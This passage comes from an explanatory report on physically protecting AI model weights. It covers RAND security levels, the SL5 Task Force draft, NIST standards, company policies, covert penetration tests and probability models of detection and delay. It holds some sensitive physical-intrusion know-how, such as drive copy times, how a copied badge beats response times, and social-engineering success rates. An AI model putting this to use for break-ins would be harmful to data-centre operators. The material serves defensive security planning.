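At SL4, neither one person nor two people colluding can reach the weights without someone else's approval. Outsiders must not be able to see the equipment through a window, and it can't stand near a thin wall shared with a space the company doesn't trust.

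SL5 adds supervision for everyone, including the most trusted staff. Inspectors look for drill holes, replaced cables and unfamiliar devices. No more than 50 gigabytes a month may leave the isolated network in any form, including on USB drives and paper. RAND wrote in 2024 that no company could yet achieve SL5, and that doing so would probably require help from the national security community.

RAND did not intend the benchmarks as a standard. The experts it interviewed largely agreed on SL1 and SL2 but were deeply divided about the top two levels. Some thought the SL3 measures would be enough against every attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder the most capable states. The benchmarks are therefore most reliable for SL1 and SL2, which cover the least dangerous attackers.

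### The SL5 Task Force's draft

Thiergart and colleagues at the SL5 Task Force have turned RAND's highest security level, SL5, into a more detailed draft standard. The Task Force, a non-profit group founded in March 2025, wants AI companies to be prepared by 2028 or 2029 to reach SL5 within six months of deciding to. Version 0.1, published in March 2026, covers only the measures that take years to prepare, such as construction and new hardware, so a measure missing from it may still be necessary.

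The draft divides a site into Red Zones and Black Zones. Any system with network access to protected information must be in a Red Zone, while a Black Zone has no network path to that information. Both can be in the same building. Because network access determines the zone, a research office in San Francisco that connects to the protected network is also a Red Zone and needs the same kind of construction as the data hall.

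Within the protected network, the systems that use the weights directly sit in "Weight Enclaves", each of which must be in a single facility. Researchers can't run code there interactively, because all code must first be tested and digitally signed. To move large amounts of data between enclaves, someone has to carry it on encrypted drives. Thiergart and colleagues acknowledge that this could make it infeasible to train one model across several sites.

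Red Zone construction follows ICD 705, a 2010 US directive on sensitive compartmented information facilities (SCIFs), the rooms where intelligence agencies handle some of their most sensitive material.

| Construction rule | What it makes harder |
|---|---|
| Walls, floor and ceiling form an enclosure without gaps, including around pipes and ducts | Climbing over a partition or through an opening |
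| Soundproofing | Listening from outside |
| No windows, or sealed and shielded ones where safety codes require them | Looking in |
| Radio shielding and separate power conditioning, known as TEMPEST measures | Reading data from signals that equipment gives off by accident |
| Wired equipment only | Sending data out by radio |
| Sensors at every entrance and motion detectors inside | Entering or hiding unnoticed |
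| Strong, alarmed conduits for cables that carry enclave traffic out of the zone | Tapping a cable between buildings |

A company may not need all of ICD 705. According to Thiergart and colleagues, the parts it needs depend on whether it is worried only about theft of weights and keys, or also about sabotage and theft of research ideas. Soundproofing, for example, is much more useful in a room where people discuss research than in a server hall.

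### Entering a Red Zone

Every Red Zone entry and exit point needs an access control vestibule. This is manageable for a data hall but awkward for an office. If each person takes 15 seconds, as in the earlier example, 200 researchers would need 50 minutes to get through one vestibule.

The draft also sorts staff into five sensitivity levels, SenL-1 to SenL-5, with deeper background checks and closer monitoring at each higher level. Only people at SenL-5 may enter a Red Zone without an escort. Everyone else, including suppliers' technicians and staff at SenL-4, needs a SenL-5 escort throughout. Two authorised people must be present at all times.

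Keeping two such people in a hall day and night takes more than eight full-time employees, twice as many as the single guard post described earlier. They also need time to escort technicians. A company with a large operations team can probably staff this, but it is harder in a research office, where either most researchers have to pass the strictest vetting or SenL-5 staff have to spend their days watching colleagues work. If the company promotes people to SenL-5 too readily to ease the problem, the top level will give little assurance that those who hold it can be trusted.

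Alarm response times come from the rules for classified rooms. Someone must respond within five minutes if sensitive material is accessible outside locked containers (open storage), or within 15 minutes if it is in approved containers whenever the room is empty. A running cluster can't be locked in a container, so five minutes seems the more suitable limit for a data hall, although the draft does not settle this.

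Even five minutes can be too long if nothing else slows the intruder down. The pocket-sized drive from the earlier example writes 500 megabytes a second, so it could store

500 megabytes × 300 seconds = 150 gigabytes

in that time. At the reduced size that RAND tells companies to assume, a terabyte of weights would take no more than three minutes and 20 seconds to copy. Response times therefore matter most when encryption, locked racks and disabled ports keep the intruder busy for longer than the guards need to arrive.

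The company also has to know who will respond. *Protecting America's data centers is becoming a local policing challenge*, a Police1 opinion piece by a writer with decades in policing and national security, warns that a dispatcher will send whichever officers are available. They may know nothing about the site or who can authorise emergency access. A dependable five-minute response probably requires guards on site, with the police as support.

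### Who certifies the room

Under ICD 705, the government accredits a classified room before anyone uses it. Under the SL5 draft, the company's own chief security officer or site security manager accredits the room. Thiergart and colleagues list as an open question whether this self-certification gives meaningful assurance compared with government accreditation.

There is good reason to doubt a company's own assessment that its data hall is secure enough. The company loses money every week that a finished hall stands idle, and the assessor works for the company and may have chosen the contractor whose work they are judging. However, the government normally accredits rooms for its own classified work, so a company without such work may have no official to ask for accreditation. RAND's SL5 benchmark calls for protection equal to that of top-secret information but does not require government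 accreditation.

As a sensible compromise, an independent inspector could examine the walls, test the doors and sample the entry records, then report the result to customers or a regulator without publishing the floor plan. This would work best if the company couldn't replace an inspector who failed the site.

Thiergart and colleagues have also not decided whether a Weight Enclave needs its own rack, room or building, how much radio shielding the racks need, or how to separate power, cooling and fire suppression that several Red Zones share. The Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce* lists working groups on machines, networks, software, supply chains and personnel, but none specifically on physical security. The draft nevertheless treats physical security as the foundation for everything else, so this gap seems worth filling before version 1.0.

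### General standards and audits

Thiergart and colleagues wrote their draft as an overlay on NIST's SP 800-53, the catalogue of controls described in the visitor section. An overlay keeps the original controls and adds stricter settings or explanations, so a company that already uses the catalogue can adopt the draft more easily and see exactly where SL5 goes further. For example, vestibules are an optional addition in SP 800-53 and aren't in NIST's low, moderate or high baseline, so a US agency can protect a high-impact system without one.

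Many private companies instead show customers an ISO 27001 certificate or a SOC 2 report. ISO 27001 is an international standard for managing information security. Its 2022 edition lists 14 physical controls, including secure perimeters and entry checks. A company can leave out a control if it justifies the decision. A certificate may also cover only some of a company's sites, so anyone relying on it should check which buildings are included.

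In a SOC 2 examination, an accounting firm assesses a company's controls against criteria set by the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants, one of which concerns physical access. A Type 1 report covers the design of the controls on a single date. A Type 2 report also covers whether they worked over a period, usually several months, so it is better evidence of how the company controls access in practice. Companies normally share the full report only with customers and others who agree to keep it confidential.

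These audits can uncover a former employee's badge that still works, or visitor records that nobody reviews. They don't require the two barriers of SL3 or the shielding of SL5, and passing one doesn't mean a company could resist a foreign intelligence service.

The Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* (2026) surveyed widely used standards, including these three, and concluded that none of the most common ones was designed for AI training. It objected that companies have to treat an AI data centre like an ordinary one or improvise additions, though it did not consider the standards wrong or unnecessary. On physical security, it found that current data centre standards rarely recommend enough protection against leaking signals, except for classified sites. It recommended starting with NIST's high baseline and adding what AI needs, much as the SL5 draft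 does.

The Security Industry Association's 2026 principles are looser still. The call for "proportionate security friction" is sensible, but two companies could apply it to the same door and reach opposite conclusions. The association has since published a reference guide, which helps security installers and consultants understand data centres' specialised infrastructure, according to *From Hot Aisles to Hyperscale, SIA Decodes Data Center Jargon* (Bosch, 2026). The guide could prevent some bad installations, but it isn't a test that a site can pass or fail.

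### NIST's unfinished standard

The US government's AI Action Plan calls for new technical standards for high-security AI data centres. NIST published its first substantial response, SP 800-239, as a draft in July 2026 and accepted comments until 25 September. *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (Guo and Tomlinson, 2026) compares AI data centres with scientific supercomputers and identifies threats to their hardware, software and storage.

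The draft has little on physical entry. Guo and Tomlinson divide a data centre into computing, storage, access and management zones, but these are groups of computers with different functions. The "access zone", for example, is where users log in over a network. The draft does not cover the site perimeter, the building, power and cooling controls, the supply chain or personnel, which are left to "a correlative initiative". Its main physical recommendation may be isolation. *A New Framework for AI Data Center Security*, a legal commentary, quotes NIST as advising "sometimes physical air-gapping", meaning no connection to outside networks.

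The other initiative was still at the discussion stage that summer. NIST held a workshop on 22 and 23 July whose topics included facility construction, physical security and personnel security. The agenda (NIST, 2026) lists a talk on a security standard framework for AI data centres by Tomlinson of the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the part of NIST that deals with advanced AI. Jair Aguirre of RAND spoke about an "SL3 Standard", and Luis Cosio of the SL5 Task Force presented AI705, a version of ICD 705 adapted to AI data centres and secure work areas.

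Neither NIST nor RAND appears to have published the text of its standard by early December 2026, and AI705 seems to be public only as a talk. RAND's could be the most useful of the three in the near term, because more companies can realistically attempt SL3 than SL5. A standard would also give auditors something firmer to check against than a benchmark that RAND said was not a standard.

Congress could make some of this compulsory. The American Security Project's *Securing U.S. AI Infrastructure* (2026) describes existing rules as a web of state and sector-specific regulations. It recommends that Congress adopt a federal framework to simplify these rules and update data centre security, including protection against physical attack. In July 2026, Senator Mark Warner proposed a package of laws covering frontier models and data centres, according to King & Spalding's *From Voluntary Engagement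 to Mandatory Access* (2026).

Data centre owners already face some federal requirements. WilmerHale's *Data Center Security* (2026) lists reviews of foreign investment and property purchases, a Justice Department data security programme, and export controls. These rules mostly concern who may own a site, receive its data or obtain its chips, and they don't address tailgating.

The vestibules and escorts that access control standards call for also can't stop attackers who don't need to enter. WilmerHale reports that drones hit two Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates in March 2026, and that a nearby strike damaged a third in Bahrain. The ICD 705 rules are mainly meant to stop information getting out, rather than to protect buildings from such strikes.

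### What the companies say

METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* counts 12 companies that have published policies on severe risks from their models, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta. METR is a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI systems. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised to publish such policies, and four more made the same promise later. The policies cover information security, but mostly for computers and networks.

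Anthropic's policy of October 2024 called for visitor logs and access restrictions at its offices. For more capable models, Anthropic expected to combine measures including "physical security", encryption, cloud security and tighter access to weights, but the policy did not describe doors or guards. Anthropic announced in May 2025 that it had activated this stronger level of protection.

OpenAI was more specific about what the industry needs than about its own practices. In a May 2024 post on secure infrastructure, it called for data centres with round-the-clock monitoring, bans on bringing data-storage devices in or out, and two-person rules. The following year, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had introduced fingerprint readers for some office rooms and increased security at its data centres. Someone still planted a recorder in an OpenAI conference room in September 2026, though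 that room may not have had a fingerprint reader.

Google DeepMind's 2025 framework uses RAND's security levels to recommend protection, up to roughly SL4 for models that could automate AI research. This makes it easier to compare with other companies' promises, but recommendations for future models don't show how current ones are protected. Google publishes more detail about its cloud data centres. Its security documentation mentions biometric checks, metal detectors, cameras, vehicle barriers and laser-based intrusion detection.

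In its 2025 framework, Meta said it would give only a small number of experts access to a model that posed the most serious risks, and would protect the model from theft as far as was technically feasible and commercially practicable. The commercial condition lets Meta decide how much security it can afford.

Outsiders can verify little of this. *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) assessed 12 developers' documents and found many commitments too vague for anyone to tell whether the company had kept them. A company that adopted the best practice of each of its peers would score 54 percent, compared with a median of about 18 percent. The scores cover risk management as a whole rather than physical security, but a promise of "physical security" without any detail is also too vague to check.

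The SL5 draft doesn't fill this gap either. Its acknowledgements list security staff from Anthropic and OpenAI and a former security chief of Google DeepMind, which suggests that the companies take the subject seriously. But Thiergart and colleagues state that being listed does not imply endorsement of the whole document. Being listed also doesn't commit any of the companies to building a Red Zone.

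Secrecy is partly justified, because details such as guard positions would help an intruder. At SL4, RAND recommends treating important details of the weight security system as sensitive. A company could still publish which security level it aims for at each type of site, whether outsiders have tested the doors, and how recently. This information wouldn't help an intruder much, and a customer could ask for confidential evidence to support it.

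### When somebody else owns the building

RAND's benchmarks are harder for an AI company to meet when it rents a data centre hall or uses a cloud provider's machines than when it owns the data centre.

| Level | What RAND's benchmark means for a tenant or cloud customer |
|---|---|
| SL2 | A standard cloud provider's guarding is enough |
| SL3 | The weights need machines that no other organisation uses, and the company or a high-end security firm must handle physical security instead of the building's owner |
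| SL4 | The equipment needs at least its own room, and RAND doubts that a standard cloud service could meet all the requirements |

The practical reason for the change at SL3 is that a landlord's guards work for all the tenants, and the landlord may admit electricians, cleaners and prospective customers the AI company doesn't know. If the company has its own staffed door further in, a mistake at the main entrance doesn't expose its servers.

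The customer will usually pay for such extras, directly or through a higher price. The landlord can spread the cost of a fence and a front gate across every tenant, but has little reason to pay for radio shielding that the next tenant may not want. A landlord might refuse to do special construction for a tenant on a short lease because the cost must be recovered sooner. For example, recovering a hypothetical $60 million takes $4 million a year before interest over a 15-year lease, compared with $12 million a year over five years.

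Guards are cheaper. At an assumed $40 an hour, one post staffed day and night costs about $350,000 a year. Two posts cost about $700,000, which is less than 1 percent of the $78 million that the computing for GPT-4 reportedly cost. Cost is therefore a weak excuse for a company training models on that scale to miss SL3, though getting the landlord to agree may be harder than paying for the guards.

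The contract should therefore specify who may enter without the tenant's permission, who approves emergency access, who receives the entry logs and who pays if the tenant wants stricter entry controls. It should also give the tenant the right to inspect and test the site. These terms are difficult to add after the servers are installed, because the landlord knows how expensive it would be for the tenant to move them.

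Audits can hide this division of responsibility. A SOC 2 report may use the carve-out method, which excludes the controls of a supplier such as a data centre operator. An AI company's report could then be entirely favourable without providing any evidence about access controls for the hall where its model weights are stored. The customer would also need the operator's report. According to its documentation, Google adds its own physical security measures when it places servers in other companies' data centres, which is a reasonable example for an AI company that rents space to follow.

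### Whether to build for SL5 now

Supporters of the SL5 draft argue that companies would lose the choice if they waited. Thiergart and colleagues say that companies can't add the necessary capabilities at short notice, because buildings take years to construct and chip makers take years to design new security features. *Accelerating AI Data Center Security*, from the policy research group IAPS, says that US data centre operators increased their spending on physical assets by 40 percent between 2022 and 2024, and that the resulting sites are not on track to withstand advanced state attackers.

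This argument is strongest for construction. A company can introduce escorts, device bans and better visitor checks in weeks or months. Adding continuous walls, shielding and space for vestibules to a working hall could require shutting part of it down. RAND similarly advised in 2024 that companies master the lower levels first but start early on any higher-level measures that take a long time.

Whether early construction is worthwhile depends on the chance of needing it. Let *c* be the extra cost of building it in now and *R* the cost of adding it later, including lost computing time. Let *q* be the chance that the company will need SL5 at that site, and *s* the chance that what it builds now will still meet the final standard. Building now is cheaper on average if

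*c* < *q* × *s* × *R*.

Suppose building costs $100 million now or $400 million later. If today's design were certain to meet the final standard, building now would pay off when *q* exceeded 25 percent, but if the design has only a 50 percent chance of meeting it, *q* has to exceed 50 percent. The draft's open questions about shielding and isolation therefore weaken the case for starting at once, and resolving them quickly may be the most useful thing its supporters can do.

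One objection is that no company competing to release better models will accept SL5's restrictions. Researchers would have to leave their phones outside, work in windowless rooms and give up writing code directly against the weights. The experts RAND consulted disagreed most about measures that would seriously harm productivity, collaboration and culture. Some wanted to limit access to the weights to a few dozen people or fewer, while others called that unnecessary, infeasible or unjustified.

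Thiergart and colleagues offer a partial answer. They describe a company that is close to fully automating AI research and would earn more from using its models internally than from selling access to them. Such a company would lose less by cutting its best models off from the internet, and fewer people would need access to them. But a company will have much less reason to accept these restrictions if it still depends on paying customers or if its rivals don't accept them too. In that case, a common requirement, set by governments or agreed between companies, would probably do more than a voluntary standard.

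A second objection is that a determined state would get in anyway, and it is most convincing when the state works through employees. A shielded room does not protect against a vetted employee whom a foreign agency has recruited or threatened, and the two-person rule fails if the agency controls both people. Thiergart and colleagues call their vetting system the strongest feasible private approximation of government clearances, but doubt that it is enough without government help.

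Physical security measures are still useful. They can force an agency to recruit two insiders, which is slower and riskier than sending a false technician, and they stop many less capable attackers. That benefit alone could justify SL3 or SL4. The extra cost of SL5 makes sense only if it improves the odds against the top-priority state operations it was designed for, and the experts disagree about whether it does.

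RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) proposes an SL5 facility that only runs finished models and does not train them. The design divides the system into strictly separated parts and uses data diodes, devices that let data travel in only one direction. It also uses mathematical proofs to check the most important components. RAND says such a facility could be built today with proven technology, whereas in 2024 it thought SL5 was not yet possible.

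This is feasible because the design limits connections, keeps the software fixed and allows few people physical access. It therefore suits a government crisis centre much better than a public chatbot or a research team that changes its code every day. RAND recommends it for national security, emergency response and pilot projects, beginning with detailed design and prototypes. Outsiders could also use a prototype to test the doors and measure how much work the restrictions prevent, which neither side of the dispute can do from a draft.

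## Testing the defences and measuring them together

A covert test is an authorised attempt to get past a site's physical security without warning the staff being tested. It can show what a receptionist does when a stranger with a plausible story arrives at closing time, which a company can't learn from an audit that checks only that a visitor policy exists and that someone keeps the logs. RAND includes physical tests from SL3 upwards. Good tests also produce numbers that a company needs to estimate whether its barriers would together stop an intruder.

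### How to set up a covert test

Physical tests carry risks that computer tests don't. *Physical Penetration Testing* (2011), a report from the University of Twente, points out that entering buildings and dealing with employees face to face raises ethical, legal and safety issues. A guard may tackle the tester, or police may arrive expecting a burglar.

The tester needs written permission from someone with the authority to give it. TrustedSec's *Physical Security Assessment Documentation*, a set of templates the testing firm prepared with outside lawyers, recommends that only a company officer sign and that a notary confirm the officer's identity. Managers in IT or security may not have the authority. If the company shares a building, the building's owner has to sign too, so an AI company that rents a data hall can't authorise a test of the landlord's front gate on its own.

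The two sides then agree on rules of engagement, which NIST (2008) defines as detailed guidelines and constraints set before a security test starts. For a building, they should cover:

- the doors, floors and hours that are open to testing
- the permitted methods, with a clear yes or no for lockpicking, damage and deceiving staff
- the goal, and anything the tester must not touch
- the people who know about the test and can stop it.

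Testers need this much detail because a wrong guess may lead them to attack somebody else's network or, in a physical test, break into a neighbour's office. Clients sometimes resist giving it. According to the Penetration Testing Execution Standard's *Pre-engagement Interactions*, clients of network tests may expect the testers to find the targets themselves, because that seems more realistic.

The tester's goal should be harmless. In a data hall, they could put a sticker on a rack instead of opening it, since a mistake with a live machine could interrupt a training run.

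The tester carries a letter of authority naming at least two contacts who will answer the phone at any hour of the test. TrustedSec advises checking the contact details beforehand. An intruder could forge such a letter, so guards should confirm it by phoning a senior manager. The tester waits with the guards until someone confirms that the test is authorised.

TrustedSec also suggests telling the police in advance if the client agrees. A company could tell just one police supervisor, who would step in only if officers were on their way. This would lower the risk of someone getting hurt while keeping the other officers unaware, so that their response could still be tested.

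To protect staff also, managers should promise before the test that nobody will face discipline for failing it, and the report should leave out employees' names. In their telephone experiment at Twente, Bullée and colleagues told each employee about the experiment straight after the call and asked why they had or hadn't followed the caller's instructions. The researchers also excluded professors, secretaries and support staff to limit disruption.

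The final report should explain what the tester did at each barrier, when anyone first noticed and how long help took to arrive. For each weakness, it should give the cause, the person responsible for fixing it and a deadline. Someone should then repeat the tester's route to check that the fixes worked.

### The Iowa courthouse arrests

In 2019, the Iowa Judicial Branch hired the security firm Coalfire to test its computer systems and buildings. The $75,000 contract named two county courthouses and the Judicial Branch Building as places where testers would try to collect documents, according to the Associated Press (2019).

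Shortly after midnight on 11 September, two Coalfire employees, Gary DeMercurio and Justin Wynn, triggered an alarm at the Dallas County Courthouse. According to *De Mercurio and Wynn's Joint Statement on Settlement with Dallas County* (2026), six officers checked their identities and authorisation and told them they were free to go. Then Sheriff Chad Leonard arrived, and the two men went to jail. Leonard insisted that he controlled the courthouse and that nobody else could authorise such work, according to Reason's *Brickbat* (2026).

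The testers initially faced charges of felony burglary and possession of burglary tools. Business Record's *Dallas County drops charges against pentesting employees testing courthouse security* reports that the charges were reduced to trespassing in October 2019. Prosecutors dropped them in late January 2020, according to Security Today's *Security Testers Charged With Breaking Into Iowa Courthouses Cleared* (2020).

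The Iowa Legislative Services Agency's *Senate Committee on Government Oversight Meeting* (2019) summarises what officials told state senators at a hearing in October 2019. The officials' accounts show that the contract had left many questions open.

| Question | What officials told the hearing |
|---|---|
| Who controls the building? | The courthouse also contains county offices, and the sheriff provides its security |
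| At what hours could testers enter? | The contract provided for court approval of tests outside 6 a.m. to 6 p.m., and officials knew of no request |
| Could they pick locks? | Yes, but court officials expected this only in areas under the courts' control that held data |
| Who knew about the test? | Neither the county sheriffs nor the State Patrol |
| Who checked the contract? | Coalfire drafted it, and no court lawyer reviewed it |

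The contract was based on documents from 2015, when Coalfire had tested only court-controlled areas, during business hours and without breaking in. Court officials expected similar methods in 2019, such as following an employee through a staff entrance or sitting at an open desk to see if anyone objected. But De Mercurio and Wynn say the client specifically asked them to focus on covert entry after hours.

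A law firm hired by the courts found the contract ambiguous and the supervision poor, but found no intent to deceive by the court administrators or Coalfire. The law firm's main criticism was that neither the administrators nor Coalfire had considered the effect on the counties that guard the courthouses (Associated Press, October 2019). It also couldn't establish whether the courts' authority over security extended beyond courtrooms, jury rooms and judges' chambers.

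The testers sued Dallas County and Leonard, and settled on 21 January 2026 for $600,000, eight times the value of the original contract, according to their lawyer, Diaz (2026), in *Settlement in DeMercurio and Wynn v. Dallas County and Chad Leonard*. Diaz calls the case a "turf war" between the sheriff and the courts. De Mercurio and Wynn believe the settlement confirms that their work was authorised, but a settlement does not decide who had authority over the building. Getting the county's signature before the test might have avoided that question.

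In October 2019, Iowa's courts began requiring legal review of testing contracts, personal approval by the court administrator and input from sheriffs. Raccoon Valley Radio reports that contracts must also specify what testers may and may not do. These rules address the causes of the arrests. The courts also banned physical break-ins and entry outside business hours, which is harder to justify. De Mercurio and Wynn say they found a door unlocked at the Dallas County Courthouse late at night, a problem that a daytime test could easily miss.

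### Laptops and office keys at Twente

In an experiment at the University of Twente, the researcher Trajce Dimkov lent laptops to 30 randomly selected staff, supposedly for a user survey. He asked them to chain the laptops to their desks, lock their doors when they went out and set a password. Students then tried 60 times to steal the laptops and succeeded 30 times, according to *Stealing for science* (2012), a university press release.

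Some staff had left their doors unlocked. Elsewhere, students persuaded cleaners or caretakers to let them in, or posed as technicians. So an employee who followed every instruction could still lose a laptop because somebody else opened the door.

The university told its security staff about the experiment in advance so that the students wouldn't be jailed. The experiment is therefore good evidence about people in offices but poor evidence about how guards respond to a suspected theft.

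In *Laptop theft*, Dimkov, Pieters and Hartel (2010) combined similar tests with records of real thefts at two universities. They concluded that cameras and access control had a limited role in stopping theft and that employees' awareness mattered most. An AI company would need more evidence before applying this conclusion to its data centre, because hundreds of outsiders may walk through a university every day, often without passing a controlled door. An AI office with many guests, interviewees and caterers is a closer comparison.

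The office-key experiment described earlier gives stronger evidence on the effect of training, because the researchers randomly chose who received it. The published paper, *The persuasion and security awareness experiment*, reports the same 37 percent rate for trained employees as CREST's summary, but a slightly higher rate of 62.5 percent for untrained ones.

Among the 118 employees, those percentages correspond to 20 of 54 and 40 of 64. The difference is 25.5 percentage points, with an approximate 95 percent confidence interval of 8 to 43 points. Training almost certainly helped, but the interval is too wide to show whether it helped a little or a lot. Half of the visitors also tried to persuade people by claiming authority, which made no significant difference.

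According to University of Twente's *UT researcher attacks colleagues* (2017), the test in which 59 percent handed over a key involved almost 200 employees, many of whom gave the stranger a whole set, including their home and car keys. *Physical location of smart key activators* found almost the same rate, and no clear difference between employees who worked near one of the building's key activators and those who worked further away. The two accounts may include some of the same visits, so they don't necessarily confirm each other.

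The lesson for an AI company's offices is fairly direct, because researchers there also trust colleagues and want to be helpful. An employee in a data hall can't give away a fingerprint as easily as a key, but may still open a door for someone who convincingly claims to need help.

### Guards at US federal buildings

In recent US tests, guards missed about half of the forbidden items that testers tried to carry in, even though guards have more training in stopping people than university staff do. GAO's *Federal Protective Service* (2025) describes 27 covert tests at 14 federal buildings. In each, an investigator tried to bring in a bag containing a baton, pepper spray or a multi-purpose tool with a knife. Contract guards found the item in 14 tests and missed it in 13.

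GAO did not choose the buildings to represent all federal sites. Even with a random sample, 13 misses in 27 tests would be compatible with a true miss rate between about 30 and 70 percent. But the Federal Protective Service (FPS), which oversees the guards, got similar results in its own tests. GAO examined 529 of these from 2020 to 2023 and excluded 41 with inadequate records. Guards had missed the item in about half of the remaining 488.

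The same guards found more than 750,000 prohibited items over those four years, but that number can't provide a detection rate because nobody knows how many items they missed. In a covert test, the tester knows there is something to find, so they can count a miss.

FPS learned less from its failures than it could have. It gave "human factor" as the cause of more than 80 percent of them, including some where the written account pointed to faulty equipment or an incomplete second search. Guards who missed a simulated bomb sometimes received unrelated training. GAO recommended recording a specific cause for each failure and matching the training to it, and the Department of Homeland Security agreed.

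These tests measured bag searches. GAO's older tests with counterfeit police badges are better evidence of whether guards would recognise an impostor. For an AI data centre, the 2025 results are mainly relevant to bans on phones and storage devices. A memory stick is smaller than a baton and has an innocent use, so it may be harder to find. But a data hall admits far fewer people than a public benefits office, so its guards can spend longer on each search.

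There is no well-known published result from a covert test of an AI company's own buildings, though companies may run such tests without publishing the results. After fixing any weaknesses found, a company could publish the share of tests in which staff noticed the tester and the typical response time. Without such figures, outsiders have to rely on evidence from universities and government offices, or on isolated incidents such as the one in Anthropic's lobby.

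### Detection, delay and response

Whether an intruder could reach the weights and get away depends on all the barriers along the route and how quickly guards arrive, so a tester's success at one door doesn't settle the question. The *VSAT Best Practice Guide* (2022) from Pool Re, a British terrorism reinsurer, describes the aim of physical measures as deterring, detecting and delaying intruders while a response is under way.

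Engineers who protect nuclear sites turn this idea into a calculation. Guards interrupt an intruder only if somebody detects the intrusion while the intruder still needs more time than the guards do. For each barrier *i*, let

- *dᵢ* be the chance that the barrier detects the intruder and someone sends guards
- *Rᵢ* be the time the intruder still needs after that point, including the work at the target
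- *T* be the time guards need to arrive.

A barrier can provide the first warning only if all the earlier ones have missed the intruder. For three barriers, the probability of interruption is therefore

*P* = *d₁* × P(*R₁* > *T*) + (1 − *d₁*) × *d₂* × P(*R₂* > *T*) + (1 − *d₁*)(1 − *d₂*) × *d₃* × P(*R₃* > *T*).

If all the times are fixed, each P(*R* > *T*) is 1 when guards can arrive in time and 0 when they can't.

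In this invented example, a data centre has a five-minute response time, and each barrier has a sensor that can detect an intruder on arrival. The delay at each barrier includes the time needed to get through it and reach the next one or, at the rack, to finish the theft.

| Barrier | Chance of detection | Delay | Time left when detected | Can guards arrive in time? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fence | 50% | 2 minutes | 9 minutes | Yes |
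| Hall door | 80% | 3 minutes | 7 minutes | Yes |
| Rack | 95% | 4 minutes | 4 minutes | No |

The probability of interruption is

0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.8 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.95 × 0 = 0.90, or 90 percent.

The sensors would detect the intruder 99.5 percent of the time, but in 9.5 percent of cases the first alarm would come from the rack, too late for the guards to intervene. Even a perfect sensor at the rack would not improve the result.

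A stronger fence that takes 12 minutes to cross would raise the total delay from 9 minutes to 19, but the probability of interruption would stay at 90 percent because delay helps only after detection. An intruder whom the fence sensor misses could spend the extra ten minutes undisturbed and would still need only seven more after reaching the hall door. Adding two minutes of delay at the rack instead would raise the probability to 99.5 percent, because the rack alarm would then leave six minutes, enough for the guards to arrive.

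Real times vary. If the intruder's remaining time and the guards' response time both follow a bell curve, the chance that guards arrive first is

P(*R* > *T*) = Φ((mean *R* − mean *T*) ÷ √(σ_R² + σ_T²)),

where σ is the standard deviation of each time and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. With standard deviations of 1.5 minutes for both, the chances at the three barriers in the original example become 97, 83 and 32 percent. The overall probability of interruption falls from 90 to about 85 percent. Drills that measure only the average response time would therefore miss part of the risk.

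A copied badge changes the result much more. Suppose it opens a gate in the fence and the hall door in ten seconds each, including the walk between them. The intruder needs only four minutes and 20 seconds from the gate to the end of the theft. Guards who need five minutes will be too late even if a sensor always detects the intruder at the gate. The company should repeat the calculation for each way in, such as climbing the fence, using a copied badge or deceiving the front desk.

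Interruption also means only that guards arrive in time. They still have to stop the intruder, which may be difficult if their instructions are to calm people down and not detain them. The model is of little use against an insider whose behaviour looks normal, because the chance of detection may be close to zero at every barrier.

### When layers fail together

If three doors each let an intruder through 10 percent of the time, it is tempting to multiply the rates:

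0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001, or 0.1 percent.

This is correct only if the failures are independent. If all three doors use the same badge system, an intruder who adds a card to its records may be able to open them all.

Let the chance of that be 5 percent. Otherwise, each door fails independently 5.26 percent of the time. The failure rate of each door is still

0.05 + 0.95 × 0.0526 ≈ 0.10,

but the chance that all three fail is

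0.05 + 0.95 × 0.0526³ ≈ 0.0501, or about 5 percent.

The true risk is 50 times higher than the figure obtained by multiplying the doors' failure rates. Testing the doors separately would not reveal this, because each would still fail 10 percent of the time. Testers have to try the whole route in one attempt and look for what the doors have in common.

A deceived guard can cause the same problem. Say that a receptionist accepts a false story 10 percent of the time, and that a second guard would do the same if the visitor came to them first. Multiplying gives a 1 percent chance of passing both. But once the receptionist has issued a genuine visitor badge, the second guard may accept it 80 percent of the time. The chance of passing both is then

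0.1 × 0.8 = 0.08, or 8 percent.

A second guard adds more protection by checking something the receptionist didn't, for example by calling the host. A fingerprint check at the data hall helps more if it runs on a separate server from the badge system and different people administer it. Two badge readers of different brands don't protect against a false record if both rely on the same list of valid badges.

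Power cuts and fire alarms can also release locks in several layers at once, and a corrupt security supervisor may control the guards, cameras and visitor list. The formula for interruption also fails to account for such shared failures, because it multiplies the chances that successive barriers miss the intruder as if each were independent. A company should recalculate the result for each shared failure it can think of, and treat the result that assumes independence as optimistic.

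### What 20 failed attempts prove

A company whose testers have failed 20 times in a row may think that its doors are secure. But if each attempt has a true chance *p* of success, the chance of 20 failures is (1 − *p*)²⁰. Setting this to 5 percent gives the highest rate that is still compatible with the record at 95 percent confidence:

(1 − *p*)²⁰ = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/20) ≈ 0.139.

If testers had a 14 percent chance of success on each attempt, about 5 percent of 20-test series would still have no successes. At that rate, an intruder who made three independent attempts would have a 36 percent chance of getting in.

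| Tests without a success | Highest success rate still compatible at 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 20 | 13.9% |
| 60 | 4.9% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 300 | 1.0% |

Dividing three by the number of tests gives a quick approximation. Few companies will run 300 realistic tests of one data hall, so pass-or-fail results alone can't show that the risk is very low.

The calculation also assumes that the tests are independent and resemble real attacks. Twenty attempts by one tester with the same story at the same door provide much less evidence than twenty independent ones, because the guards may recognise the tester. Guards who have heard that tests are due will also be unusually alert. If the company moves offices or replaces its badge system, it can't assume that the old results still apply.

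One successful attempt to get in is often more informative than many failed ones because it reveals a specific weakness to repair. Failed attempts can also be useful if the testers record when staff noticed them and how long guards took to arrive. A company can use those figures in the formula for interruption, and it can also measure guards' response times in ordinary drills, without deceiving anybody.

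### Fairness to staff and the tester's skill

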